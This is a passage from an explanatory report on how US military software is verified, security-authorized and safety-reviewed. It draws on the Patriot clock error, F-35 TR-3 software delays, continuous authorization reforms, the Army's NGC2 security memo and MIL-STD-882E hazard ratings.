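The first three columns are GAO's. The last is scaled up proportionally from a measurement in Israel, where the window had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. Once the shift reaches 50 percent, the Patriot can no longer track a Scud. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so it was searching far from the missile. GAO's distances imply a missile speed of about 2,000 meters per second, but elsewhere GAO gives a Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour. At that speed, the shift after 100 hours would be closer to 575 meters, which is still too large for the Patriot to track the missile.

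The Army had notice of the Patriot's timing error two weeks before the attack on Dhahran. American commanders had decided against attaching data recorders to their Patriots because they feared the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did use them, and the Patriot project office in Huntsville, Alabama, received their data on February 11. The office had been adapting the software since August 1990 as it learned how Scuds fly, and modified it six times during the conflict. It corrected the time calculation in a version released on February 16. Arranging air and ground transport in wartime took ten days, and the new version reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack.

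On February 21, the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the window and that a software change was coming. The office did not specify how long a run was too long. Officials assumed that nobody ran a Patriot long enough for it to lose track of targets, and they thought even the Israelis' eight hours was atypical. They also had not used the Israeli data to work out when the error would become disabling, although the arithmetic is simple. A shift of 20 percent in 8 hours is 2.5 percent an hour, which reaches 50 percent after 20 hours. An instruction to restart the computer every few hours would have kept the error small, and each restart would have taken 60 to 90 seconds.

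Haste explains little of the Patriot's failure. The system's limited precision came with a computer based on a 1970s design. Its designers had meant it to defend Europe against aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about 1,500 miles per hour, and to move after a few hours at one site. Used that way, the error would have stayed small. In the Gulf, Patriots stood in fixed positions for days and faced targets more than twice as fast. GAO reports that the Army had run an endurance test by September 1991, after the war, but does not report that anyone had cancelled one to save time. In August 1990, the Army needed to re-examine the limits of the system's intended use, because the use had changed. The pressure of making six wartime modifications may have prevented that, but GAO's account does not show that it did.

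Dhahran is also an argument for speed. The project office wrote and released a correction within five days, and a slightly faster delivery would have given the battery a working tracking window. The missing test could have exposed the fault in seconds if engineers had set the clock to 3.6 million ticks and compared the computer's answer with 360,000 seconds. This kind of test works only for a fault that somebody has thought to look for, so long-running systems also need real endurance tests.

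### The F-35's new computers

The F-35 fighter has a much longer record of verification falling behind production. In 2018 the program planned to deliver 66 improvements, known as Block 4, by 2026, including new weapons, radar enhancements and collision-avoidance technology. Many of them depend on Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), a $1.9 billion package of hardware and software that includes a faster processor, more memory and new cockpit displays. Nearly all the older jets in the fleet have its predecessor, TR-2.

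The first TR-3 software was meant only to make the functions of the TR-2 jets work on the new hardware. Regression testing should suit that goal very well, because the TR-2 jets can supply the expected result for almost every test. But test pilots found that the software did not start up reliably, and further tests showed problems with the radar and cockpit displays, according to GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025). Lockheed Martin, which builds the aircraft, had planned to deliver the first TR-3 jets in July 2023. The services refused them for a year, while Lockheed kept building and parking jets.

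The program ended the standoff in July 2024 by lowering its requirements for the software. Developers made the software stable by disabling combat functions that TR-2 jets already had, and the services began accepting TR-3 jets for training. The government withholds about $5 million per jet and will release part of it when Lockheed meets conditions such as showing that the weapons work. By May 2025 the program had accepted 174 of these jets, so the total withheld would be roughly $870 million.

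Officials accepted the jets because they thought it too risky to leave more than 100 fighters parked at the contractor's facilities, where one accident could damage many of them, and because pilots needed aircraft to train in. They also knew the jets' limitations, unlike a brigade that receives an application with an undiscovered fault. But accepting the jets reduced their leverage, since withholding $5 million from a delivered jet puts less pressure on the contractor than refusing the jet. GAO also concluded that the program had partly created the dilemma by planning high production rates while TR-3 was unfinished.

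In *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter (JSF)*, a chapter of its fiscal 2024 annual report, the independent test office (DOT&E) had warned that by its estimate, dedicated operational testing of TR-3 jets would begin about two years after the first ones reached the field. *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of the office's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (March 2026), counted 158 TR-3 jets delivered by the end of September 2025, none of them combat-capable. GAO's earlier figure was higher, possibly because it included jets for other countries. The program had judged its first two versions of TR-3 software unsuitable for operational testing and now planned to start with the third.

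Meanwhile, the software for the older jets was also slipping. DOT&E compared its last three versions:

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterations planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Iterations needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| Planned release | April 2021 | May 2022 | March 2023 |
| Actual release | September 2021 | May 2022 | Not yet released |
| First developmental flight to release | 13 months | 13 months | More than 45 months |
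| All planned functions included | Yes | No | No |

In February 2024 the operational testers ordered a halt to testing of 30R08 because of critical deficiencies and poor stability. During fiscal 2025 they wrote 17 deficiency reports on it, six in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which the office called "an indication of inadequate integration and regression testing". The program had converted most of its developmental test aircraft to TR-3, so operational testers spent much of the year flying unfinished versions of 30R08 to help the developers find faults. They began dedicated operational testing in September 2025 and reported that the latest version was more stable.

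News coverage has sometimes confused the two upgrades. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades ‘Stagnated’ as Jets Fly Iran Missions* (2026) described TR-3 as "predominately unusable" for most of the previous year. The test office used nearly the same words about 30R08, the software for the older jets.

Neither TR-3 nor Block 4 gave the F-35 fleet any new combat capability in fiscal 2025. As of September 2025, program officials expected the first combat-capable TR-3 jets in 2026, three years late. They had also cut Block 4 to what they thought they could deliver by 2031 and postponed improvements that need a better engine. An outside review in 2024 had concluded that many of the original improvements would not reach the fleet until the mid-2030s. Breaking Defense (2026) reported in August that the estimated cost of buying the F-35 had risen by $51 billion to about $536.3 billion, though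 that sum covers far more than software.

The unfinished software has also affected readiness. GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could perform all their missions fell from 38 percent in fiscal 2021 to 25 percent in fiscal 2025. Air Force officials attributed part of the 2025 decline to software problems that limited what new jets could do, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*. The longer decline must have other causes, since it began before any TR-3 jet arrived.

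Hardware problems also contributed to the delay. The new processor's design was immature, its supplier delivered too few units and delivered them late, and in February 2025 the production line was short of more than 1,600 parts for TR-3 hardware. A longer test schedule might have caught the functions that stopped working between software versions, which is the fault most clearly due to poor verification, but it would not have fixed the parts shortage.

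### The case for small releases

The F-35's modernization plan, which was supposed to be a model of the modern approach, follows an "agile" framework, in which developers are supposed to build software in small pieces, show each piece to users and correct it before going further. Civilian teams that work this way often release a new version every couple of weeks. The test office found that the F-35 program had failed to meet those expectations and had instead spent nearly four years flying and fixing one series of software.

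The case for small releases is still good. Users who see an early version of the fire-request application can point out that the confirm button is too close to the cancel button before the contractor has built forty screens the same way. In a June 2026 report, GAO compared the traditional method to a company's spending ten years and $10 billion on a "Smartphone of the Future" without letting users try a prototype.

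Small releases also make faults easier to trace. Suppose a regression test that passed on the previous release now fails. If the new version contains 400 changes, an engineer can find the faulty one by removing half of them, rerunning the test and repeating the search in whichever half contains the fault. This takes up to nine reruns. With ten changes it takes up to four. The five extra reruns matter far more when each requires a fighter flight than when the test runs on a server.

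The price of frequent releases is frequent regression testing, so they are practical only if most of the tests are automated. If testing a version by hand takes m hours, building the automated tests takes A hours and each automated run still needs a hours of human attention, automation pays for itself once the number of releases exceeds

A / (m − a)

For the fire-request application, regression testing might take 300 hours per release by hand, or 1,500 hours to automate and 10 for each run afterwards. Automation would break even after 5.2 runs, so the contractor comes out ahead at the sixth release. A manager with a deadline two releases away will consider only the 1,500 hours. A short schedule can therefore discourage the investment that would make the program fast, and a program that releases often without automating tends to drop its regression tests.

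### How many programs work this way

In 2018 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended a set of modern software practices. The first recommendation was to create a software factory, a shared set of tools that lets developers, users and managers work together daily. By then, software was a driver of risk on about 60 percent of acquisition programs, according to LaPlante's briefing on the board's study.

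Programs have been slow to adopt agile methods and have often overstated their use of them. Breaking Defense's *DoD ‘Agile’ Software Development Still Too Slow* (2020) reported that 22 of the 42 major weapon programs in GAO's 2020 annual survey claimed to use agile methods, but only six met the private-sector standard for delivery. A year later, six of 36 programs told GAO that they delivered software to users in less than three months. Nextgov's *Pentagon Weapons Programs Still Struggle to Use Modern Software Practices, Watchdog Says* reported that major programs also said they struggled to finish software in time to test it. Outside weapons, GAO found that four of ten software programs fell short on the metrics and tools for managing agile development, according to ExecutiveGov (2024).

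GAO's latest figures, from July 2026, are mixed. It counted 51 weapon programs that reported a modern software approach, down from 55 a year earlier. A larger percentage used elements such as user feedback and modular contracts, and the number using none of the recommended metrics and tools fell. More programs had adopted the Defense Science Board's practices, but fewer than half reported using a software factory or treating one as a key criterion in choosing a contractor. Only three of the 51 were using the software pathway, up from none, more than a year after Hegseth had made it the preferred route.

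The pathway matters because department policy requires agile practices for programs that use it but not for other weapon programs, according to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Ensure Full Implementation of Agile Principles*. A program outside the pathway can hold agile meetings and use agile terms while its requirements stay fixed for years.

Only four of 48 programs had begun or planned to test a complete digital prototype in a simulated operating environment. At least 30 of 41 programs had tested or planned to test a physical prototype in realistic conditions, but only five of the 41 planned to connect it to a digital model that met GAO's standards. Without that connection, engineers can't use the test results to correct the model as easily.

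All these numbers measure whether programs report using certain methods. They do not show whether those programs deliver software with fewer faults, and GAO has not published that comparison. The engineering argument for automated regression testing is strong enough without it. The argument that agile methods protect a program from schedule pressure is weaker. For example, the Air Force program to improve the F-22 fighter's sensors reports using agile and related methods. When a failed component delayed the program's first flight test with the new hardware from March to May 2026, the program kept its September completion date and cut the time for flight tests.

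### Signs of weak verification

The trend in open defects is more informative than the total. If testers find 40 faults a month and the contractor repairs 30, the backlog will grow by 60 before a release six months away. A shrinking backlog is good news only if the testers are testing as hard as before. The size of the backlog also depends on what the program counts as a closed defect. The F-35 program keeps a list of ways in which its jets depart from the contract, and 475 of the 830 items were still open in March 2025, some after 15 years. It closes an item once the production line has the fix and work on delivered jets has started, so some jets can still have the problem. It also closes some items by accepting the departure in exchange for, say, a lower price.

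Release dates can mislead in the same way. The F-35's 30R07 software reached the field in the month planned, but without all of its planned functions. The Air Force's new radar for the B-52 bomber will perform 20 of the 25 functions the service first asked for. The Air Force calls this a "minimum viable product", meaning a deliberately small first version that developers then build on. GAO objected that the Air Force had reached this version by removing requirements after spending time and money developing them. Dropping the five functions may be sensible, since the radar already contains them and a later program could connect them to the aircraft. But anyone judging the program should compare each version with the original list of functions.

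Every release should also come with regression results that show which old tests the engineers reran, on exactly which version, and how many failed. If the results are missing, the engineers may not have run the tests. A perfect score is worth questioning if the number of tests has fallen since the last release, because a team in a hurry can disable a failing test. When users report that a function has stopped working, as the F-35's testers did, the regression tests either did not cover it or did not stop the release.

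When an F-35's mission systems become unstable in flight, the pilot may have to reset them, which could be disastrous in combat. The jet's maintenance system cannot log these resets automatically, and pilots have tended not to mention them afterwards, so the official reliability figures understate the problem.

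## Cybersecurity review and permission to use a network

An application can pass every regression test and still have flaws that let an enemy in, because its specification mostly describes what soldiers will do with it. A cybersecurity review considers how someone could read the fire requests, change a grid square, or shut the application down just before an attack. The review ends with a decision on whether to grant an authorization to operate.

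### The ordinary authorization

For more than a decade, the Defense Department has reached this decision through a procedure called the Risk Management Framework. For the imaginary fire-request application, it would go roughly as follows:

1. The program office categorizes the system. It rates as low, moderate or high the harm that would follow if someone read its data, altered it or made it unavailable. An altered grid square could kill soldiers, so the application would rate high for alteration.
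2. The office chooses controls, meaning safeguards, from a federal catalogue of more than a thousand. Higher ratings require more of them, and this application might need several hundred. One control limits each user to the data that the user's job requires. Another records what every user does.
3. The contractor builds the controls in, and assessors check them. They read documents, interview engineers, inspect settings and run scanning tools.
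4. The program office lists every control that is missing or weak, with a planned repair and a date for each.
5. The authorizing official reads the results and decides. The official can approve the application for up to three years, approve it on condition that certain repairs follow, permit it for testing only, or refuse.

This process is slow because people do most of it by hand. In a January 2025 report, the Defense Innovation Board blamed manual reviews and extensive documentation for holding up critical software, according to a summary in *SWIFT to Launch May 1*, an alert from the law firm PilieroMazza. The official also has a reason to delay, because an intrusion would be traced to the official's signature, while the brigade bears the consequences of waiting. Asking for one more document is therefore always safer for the official.

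The procedure can also become a check of documents instead of the system itself. An assessor who reads a good password policy may mark the control as met even though an administrator has chosen an easily guessed password. The assessment also describes only one version on one date. A team that releases software every two weeks will issue 78 versions during a three-year authorization. Major changes are supposed to trigger a new review, which gives the team a reason to call its changes minor.

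### What testers found before 2018

In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO showed how little the paperwork guaranteed. Its auditors read reports of tests from 2012 to 2017 in which small teams of the Defense Department's own testers tried to break into weapons, take control and stay hidden. In nearly every weapon they tested, the teams found vulnerabilities that could make its mission fail, and they often needed only simple tools.

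Two testers got into one system within an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. Several weapons ran commercial software that still had its factory password. One team made a message appear on the operators' screens telling them to insert two quarters to continue.

Operators often failed to notice the attacks. One system's intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so its operators had learned to ignore it. The testers crashed another system, but nobody suspected an attack because the system often crashed by itself.

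Program officials told GAO that their systems were secure and dismissed some test results as unrealistic, partly because the testers had received inside information. GAO answered that real attackers have more time and money than a test team, and that the information helps make up the difference. Programs also did not reliably fix the vulnerabilities that testers found. One program had corrected only one of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. Its officials said they had worked out a solution and blamed the contractor for not carrying it out.

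Most of these weapons came from the traditional acquisition process, which allowed years for security reviews. GAO mainly blamed the department's habit of protecting its office networks while neglecting its weapons. A hurried program could still do worse than the traditional process, but that process set a low standard.

### Continuous authorization

Under continuous authorization, the official judges the software team and the team's tools and monitoring. The team can then release new versions without a new signature, as long as the automated checks stay in place. For this authorization, a February 2022 department memorandum requires the team to monitor its security controls continuously, be able to respond to attacks as they happen, and build its software with an approved set of secure tools. The DoD chief information officer's website lists the memorandum, evaluation criteria and an implementation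 guide.

Suppose an engineer changes how the fire-request application reads map coordinates. An automated chain of tools, called a pipeline, builds the new version, reruns the regression tests, scans the code for known types of weakness and lists the software's components. If a check fails, the pipeline blocks the release. The official can monitor the results and withdraw the authorization if they worsen.

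This gives the official much more recent evidence than a three-year-old assessment, but most of it comes from the development team's own tools. Who controls the settings on those tools therefore matters more than the number of scans. For example, a pipeline might block any release with a high-severity flaw, but if the team can change that setting by itself, it can let a flawed version through on the day of a deadline without asking anyone to accept the risk.

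The department's current rules deal with part of this problem. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction in force since September 8, 2026, directs the services to use continuous authorization and to treat pipelines as critical infrastructure that needs its own authorization and monitoring. Testers must attack the pipelines as well as the applications. Programs must have independent government testers run periodic cybersecurity tests, even where automation supplies much of the evidence. All software on the department's networks must come with machine-readable evidence of what it contains, how it was built and how secure it is.

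The instruction does not cover software funded from the department's research and prototype budgets until that software moves into acquisition or operational use. This gap matters for hurried programs because a division can train on a prototype and start to rely on it before anyone declares that the move has happened. Services can also ask for exceptions.

### The Software Fast Track

Katie Arrington, then the department's acting chief information officer, announced the Software Fast Track in April 2025 to speed up authorization, especially for software that a company has already built. The vendor supplies a software bill of materials, which lists every component in its product, and an outside assessor supplies another. According to DevX, the assessor also rates the company on 12 risk factors, including its cybersecurity and financial health. Arrington said that the department would use language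 models to look for anomalies and would investigate any difference between the two lists.

If the vendor of the fire-request application lists 212 components and the assessor finds 219, the department should ask about the other seven. They may be harmless, or one may be abandoned open-source code with a well-known flaw. When researchers discover a new flaw in a component, the department can also search the lists to find every affected application within minutes.

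Even when the two lists match, the code that the vendor wrote itself may have flaws, such as one that lets any user open any file. The assessor's independence is also uncertain, since an assessor who depends on vendors for business has a reason to be lenient. Unlike self-certification, however, the Fast Track keeps an outside check.

MeriTalk's *Pentagon Plans to Release Final SWFT Framework in July* reported that the department received over 500 responses when it asked industry for advice, and that officials planned to draft the framework by the end of July 2025. After the department published a summary of the responses in December, GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon SWFT Responses Back Shift to Continuous Software Authorization* described the program as changing from a "90-day sprint" into a permanent system. The September 2026 instruction makes component lists mandatory but does not require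 a second list from an outside assessor, and its procedures do not mention the Fast Track by name.

### The Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct

In September 2025, the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace the whole Risk Management Framework. Officials had vowed for months to "blow up" the old framework, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Unveils New Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct*. They complained that it relied too much on static checklists and manual processes and did not account for operational needs, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* (2025).

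The Construct divides a system's life into five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operate. Engineers are supposed to design security in from the start, test it against realistic threats and monitor it throughout the system's use. One of the Construct's ten principles, reciprocity, means that an organization accepts another's security assessment instead of repeating it. This saves a lot of work when both organizations use the software in the same way. It is riskier when an application that passed its assessment on an office network moves to a brigade's radio network, where the enemy may capture a tablet.

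The Risk Management Framework remains in effect, at least on paper, although its replacement, the Cyber Security Risk Management Construct, has been announced. The *DoW Cybersecurity Policy Chart* (November 2025) from CSIAC, a department information center, still included the instruction that governs the Framework. DoD CIO's *Cyber Security Risk Management Construct Strategic Tenets* lists better training for practitioners of the old framework among the Construct's principles. Under the September 2026 instruction, officials are still expected to issue authorizations to operate, and its procedures don't name the Construct.

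Habits may change more slowly than documents. Shery Thomas, an information technology officer at Navy Installations Command, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOW Cyber Construct Aims for ‘Machine-Speed’ Defense* that the biggest hurdle was getting people to stop thinking in terms of a three-year approval.

| Process | Main evidence | What it drops or reduces | Who supplies the evidence | Position in late 2026 |
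|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary authorization | Assessment of each control, list of gaps | (The baseline) | Program office and assessors | Officials still issue authorizations |
| Continuous authorization | Scans and tests of every version, monitoring, periodic government tests | A new signature for each release | Mostly the development team's tools | Policy for all the services |
| Software Fast Track | Two component lists, outside assessment of the company | Manual paperwork | Vendor and outside assessor | Component lists are mandatory; the rest is less clear |
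| Risk Management Construct | Threat-based tests, continuous monitoring | Static checklists, repeated assessments | Automated tools, testers and other organizations | Announced as the replacement, but parts of the old framework remain |

### Scanning and repair

These reforms assume that military organizations regularly scan their networks and fix the vulnerabilities they find, but the department's Office of Inspector General has often found otherwise. DoW OIG (2026), dated June 29, summarized 12 reports published between March 2019 and May 2026. Eleven described recurring failures to find vulnerabilities, repair them or install updates on time. The twelfth described the good practice of scanning products before buying or using them.

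The Air Force did not always repair critical vulnerabilities. Some contractors that held military information did not promptly find or repair their own, although their contracts required it. The Defense Information Systems Agency offered mobile applications with known flaws. One flaw, publicly known since August 2020, could let an attacker run malicious code on an Android phone.

Of the 41 recommendations in these reports, 35 are closed, which means that the inspector general's staff verified the department's correction. But similar problems kept turning up in other organizations over seven years, so the corrections do not seem to have spread beyond the organizations that were audited. The public version of the summary blacks out the April 2025 findings on how well the department's systems scan and patch, so outsiders cannot tell how common the failures are.

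Slow scanning has become more dangerous. If an organization scans once every 30 days, an average of 15 days will pass before a scan can find a newly published flaw, and the repair comes later. The inspector general's office warns that attackers can now target a known weakness within hours. It cites an unnamed developer's AI model that identified more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities during testing. A team with a continuous authorization but monthly scans would have the speed of the new system without the monitoring meant to make it safe.

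### Reading an authorization

An authorization is weak evidence that anyone checked the software thoroughly. An approval for a platform may not cover the applications that other companies run on it, and a team in a hurry can get approval sooner by leaving the difficult parts of the system outside the authorization boundary. An approval from March may also be for software that the team has since replaced several times.

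The list of gaps can show whether the program has deferred its security work. Some deferral is normal, but if the official has renewed a conditional approval several times and the same repairs keep getting new dates, the conditions no longer constrain the program. A shorter list doesn't necessarily mean the system is more secure, since a gap can be removed because an engineer fixed it or because an official accepted it. The military accepted one such gap for years when it flew Predator drones that transmitted unencrypted video.

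Knowing who signed the approval also helps. If the usual official refused and a more senior one approved the same version a week later, the senior official overruled a bad result. The file should also contain at least one report from people who tried to break into the system. Without one, it holds only evidence that the programs in GAO's 2018 study could also have produced.

### Next Generation Command and Control

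Such files rarely become public. An exception is an internal memo about the Army's Next Generation Command and Control system, which the 4th Infantry Division in Colorado has been testing in monthly exercises.

On July 18, 2025, the Army announced a flexible prototype agreement, worth $99.6 million over 11 months, with a team led by the defense company Anduril (U.S. Army, *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award*, 2025). Anduril's partners included the data-analysis company Palantir. The team had taken part in the Army's earlier experiments, and a battalion had used an early version of the system in March. GAO later reported that the Army had rated the prototype's technical risk as low because it considered the project a larger-scale continuation of earlier work.

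On September 5, seven weeks after the award, Gabriele Chiulli wrote in a memo that the NGC2 prototype had "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*). Chiulli was chief technology officer in the office of the Army's chief information officer and the prototype's authorizing official. According to the memo, which Breaking Defense obtained, the Army had to treat the system as "very high risk" because of the likelihood that an enemy could gain lasting, undetectable access.

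*Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025), a Reuters report, describes the system's main problems. Any authorized user could open all the applications and data, regardless of clearance or job. The system kept no log of what users did. It also hosted applications from other companies that had not gone through an Army security assessment. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code, and three others each had over 200 vulnerabilities that still needed assessment.

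The large numbers are the least alarming part because many of the findings may have been false alarms. "Needed assessment" means that nobody had yet decided which were real. If an engineer needs half an hour for each, 600 findings take 300 hours, so four engineers could assess them in about two weeks. The first two problems are worse, especially together. One stolen password could have given a thief access to everything on the system, and without a log the Army could not have determined what the thief had read or changed. Limiting access and recording activity are among the most basic controls in the federal catalogue.

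### The live-fire exercise

Nine days after the memo, the division began its first live-fire exercise with the system. *'It's about lethal formations'* (Heininger, 2025), an Army article, reports that the new artillery software arrived on a Sunday night. Soldiers trained on it the next day and used it on the firing range that afternoon. Anduril later said soldiers fired 26 howitzer missions during the exercise.

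Soldiers liked the new software after years of working around the faults of the old artillery system, which the Army began fielding in 1995. The new software was much faster in a side-by-side comparison. In Army Times' *Early drops of new Army command software delight artillerists in drill* (2025), the division's commander, Major General Patrick Ellis, said the gun was ready to fire before its crew had finished digging it in. This is good evidence that the software was fast and easy to use, but it doesn't show whether an intruder could have been watching.

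The timetable left less than a day to examine the artillery software after it arrived. The Army may have scanned it earlier, and the exercise took place on a training range rather than in combat. But the exercise went ahead on a platform that its own authorizing official had just rated very high risk.

### The replies and the repairs

When the memo became public in early October, Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot" and said the company had dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had been found in its platform. That may be true of code flaws, since the counts covered other companies' applications, but it does not address the complaints about open access and missing logs, which concerned the whole system.

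The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, who supervised Chiulli, defended the review. In a statement carried by BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’*, he said the review had helped the Army with "triaging cybersecurity vulnerabilities" and reducing them. In an interview on October 3, he said that the teams had fixed many problems within days or weeks and that he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. The headline of Collins (2025), *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks*, was therefore slightly overstated. Garciga also expected that Palantir's cloud service, which the system relies on, could receive a continuous authorization the following week.

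Brigadier General Shane Taylor, the program executive, told Army Times that after the first exercise the Army had "rapidly burned down those risks to an acceptable level". He said later exercises would include red teaming, in which testers attack the system. It is unclear from his statement whether the risks were acceptable when the howitzers fired.

The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that the version of the 2026 defense bill then before Congress would withhold half of the program's development money until the Army Secretary submitted a report on the program.

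### From prototype to the rest of the Army

The Army kept to its fast schedule. According to the U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026), it ended the prototype phase with a large exercise in the Mojave Desert and announced on July 29, 2026, that the system was ready for use across the force. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said the biggest risk to national defense was "not moving fast enough". Ellis described the system as "functional but not optimized".

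In September, III Armored Corps became the first unit to give up an older network for the new system under a consolidated process (Lawrence, 2026, *III Armored Corps receiving baseline NGC2 capabilities*). In October, the Army awarded $93.6 million to nine companies that will build applications for the system (Ceder, 2026, *US Army taps 9 companies to build next-gen command and control software*). Each new application needs a security review, and unreviewed applications were one of the memo's main complaints.

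GAO's August 2026 review of the system is about schedule and cost, so it does not settle whether the repairs worked. It found that the Army wanted to equip 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032 but had neither a detailed schedule nor an estimate of the total cost. The Army had requested about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2026 alone. GAO did not discuss the September memo, but it noted that after an exercise in early 2026, the Army's test command listed a review of system vulnerabilities among the subjects for future tests, so important security work remained five months after the memo.

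Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* describes the more regular routine the Army now has for a system that combines more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who oversees the program, said that every application goes through code scans, a risk assessment and a technical review before it enters the operational environment. Security teams continue to scan the software in use, and Army officials say they have turned away vendors that could not meet the requirements. Army Cyber Command assessed the system's defenses during the past year's tests and gave its findings to the developers. In one recent test, monitoring tools detected odd behavior in an application and automatically quarantined it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it.

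If the routine works as Welch describes, it addresses the complaint about unreviewed applications. The quarantine also suggests that the Army can now see at least some of the activity on the system. But these accounts come from the Army, and Axios doesn't report the results of the Cyber Command assessments. A published count of open vulnerabilities, or a second memo from the authorizing official, would be better evidence than a description of the process.

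The repairs also had to be practical for soldiers to use. An early version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly type long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders pressed the vendors to let soldiers log in once, with further security checks running in the background. That probably improved security as well as convenience, because people tend to work around safeguards they can't use.

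### A shortcut or a working review

Defenders of the program can argue that the review worked. Prototypes are expected to have faults, and the responsible official found them within seven weeks and described them bluntly. The Army says that repairs followed quickly. In a traditional program, the same discovery might have come years later, after engineers had built the rest of the system on top of the open access. Ellis made a similar argument to Axios, saying "It would take forever" if the Army built the whole system first and then took it apart for security scans.

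The main evidence for a shortcut comes from Chiulli, who saw "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight or process". The Army had put other companies' applications on the platform before assessing them. Chiulli had good access to the facts and no obvious reason to exaggerate. Critics can also point to the exercise, which began on September 14 despite the memo. If the Army had not fixed the access and logging problems by then, someone had to accept the risk, and the public replies from the Army and the companies do not identify that person.

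Both readings are partly right. The Army took a shortcut when it hosted unassessed applications, but it found the problem through its own review early enough for repairs to be fairly cheap. The harm was probably limited because one division was experimenting with a prototype and still had its old systems available. That argument weakens as more units receive the system. During the Mojave exercise, some soldiers temporarily lost their connection to parts of it, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets. A corps that has handed back its old network has fewer alternatives if it receives another very-high-risk memo after the software has been delivered.

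## Safety review of software that can injure or kill

Software can kill people even when no enemy has tampered with it. For example, a fire-request application can show a friendly platoon in the wrong grid square. Safety reviewers therefore have to decide how thoroughly to check the software involved in each hazard.

### How the US standard rates software

The Defense Department's standard for safety review is *MIL-STD-882E*, issued in 2012. A conference briefing named after the standard (Gill, 2012) divides the process into eight steps, from documenting the approach to managing risk for as long as the system is in use.

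Engineers first rate each hazard by the worst harm it could plausibly do. A catastrophic mishap could kill or permanently disable someone, or cost at least $10 million. A critical one could leave someone partly disabled or put at least three people in hospital. Marginal and negligible mishaps do less harm.

For a mechanical part, engineers would next estimate how often it will fail. Thousands of old pumps show how quickly a new pump is likely to wear out, but newly written code has no such history. The standard therefore has engineers rate how much control the software has over the hazard. They combine that rating with the severity to get an index from 1 to 5, where 1 calls for the most checking. NDIA, a defense industry association, published a briefing that reproduces the matrix:

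| Software's control over the hazard | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous: nothing else can step in in time | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Semi-autonomous: an independent safeguard has time to step in | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Redundant: something else must complete the command, and independent backups cover each hazard | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Influential: the software only informs a decision | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
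| No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines which checks the program must do, and how much risk it must declare if it leaves them unfinished:

| Index | Required checks | Risk if unfinished | Who can accept that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Analysis of requirements, architecture, design and code; in-depth safety testing | High | The service's top acquisition official |
| 2 | The same, without the code analysis | Serious | The program executive officer |
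| 3 | Analysis of requirements and architecture; in-depth safety testing | Medium | The program manager |
| 4 | Safety testing | Low | The program manager |
| 5 | None | None | Nobody needs to |

A program on an accelerated schedule can therefore skip the code analysis and still comply with the standard if a sufficiently senior official signs to accept a high risk. A representative of the future users must also agree to any high or serious risk. The official must sign before anyone is exposed to the hazard, so the rule covers trials as well as combat. If the program finishes the checks, its engineers use the results to reassess the risk, according to another NDIA briefing.

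### The steering software of an unmanned boat

If the Navy tests a fast uncrewed boat while sailors watch from support boats nearby, one hazard is that the steering software turns the boat toward the sailors. A collision could kill them, so the severity is catastrophic.

The engineers should rate the software as autonomous, even though the program office might call it semi-autonomous because an operator on shore has a stop button. The button is not much of a safeguard at 35 knots, when the boat covers 18 meters a second. If the boat turns toward a support boat 100 meters away and needs 60 meters to stop, the operator has about 2.2 seconds to notice the turn and press the button, and any delay in the video link shortens that time.

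A better safeguard would be a separate device that runs none of the steering software and cuts the engine whenever the boat comes within 200 meters of a beacon on a support boat. That would justify the semi-autonomous rating. But the index for a catastrophic hazard is 1 in either case, so the engineers still have to analyze the code.

The program office can avoid the code analysis more easily by arguing that a collision would injure sailors but not kill them. The hazard is then classified as critical, which gives semi-autonomous software an index of 2. This change can save weeks of work but does not make the boat any safer.

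Once the engineers have done all the checks and repaired what they found, they estimate how likely the collision is over the boat's life. If they call it "remote", the risk is serious and the program executive officer must accept it. If they call it "improbable", the risk is medium and the program manager can accept it, so the program manager has an obvious interest in the estimate. In the standard's example figures, "improbable" means less than one chance in a million. By the zero-failure rule, testers would need about three million boat lifetimes without a collision to show that by trials alone, so the claim has to rest on analysis.

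Hazards from autonomy and artificial intelligence go through the same process, according to AcqNotes, a reference site on defense acquisition. Weapons that select their own targets also fall under a separate directive.

### The code review that stopped early

In 1993, the British Ministry of Defence had to decide what to do about helicopter software that its reviewers could not finish checking. It had hired Boeing in 1990 to upgrade 32 Chinook transport helicopters to the Mk 2 version. The upgrade included a computer called FADEC (Full Authority Digital Electronic Control), which controlled the flow of fuel to each helicopter's two engines.

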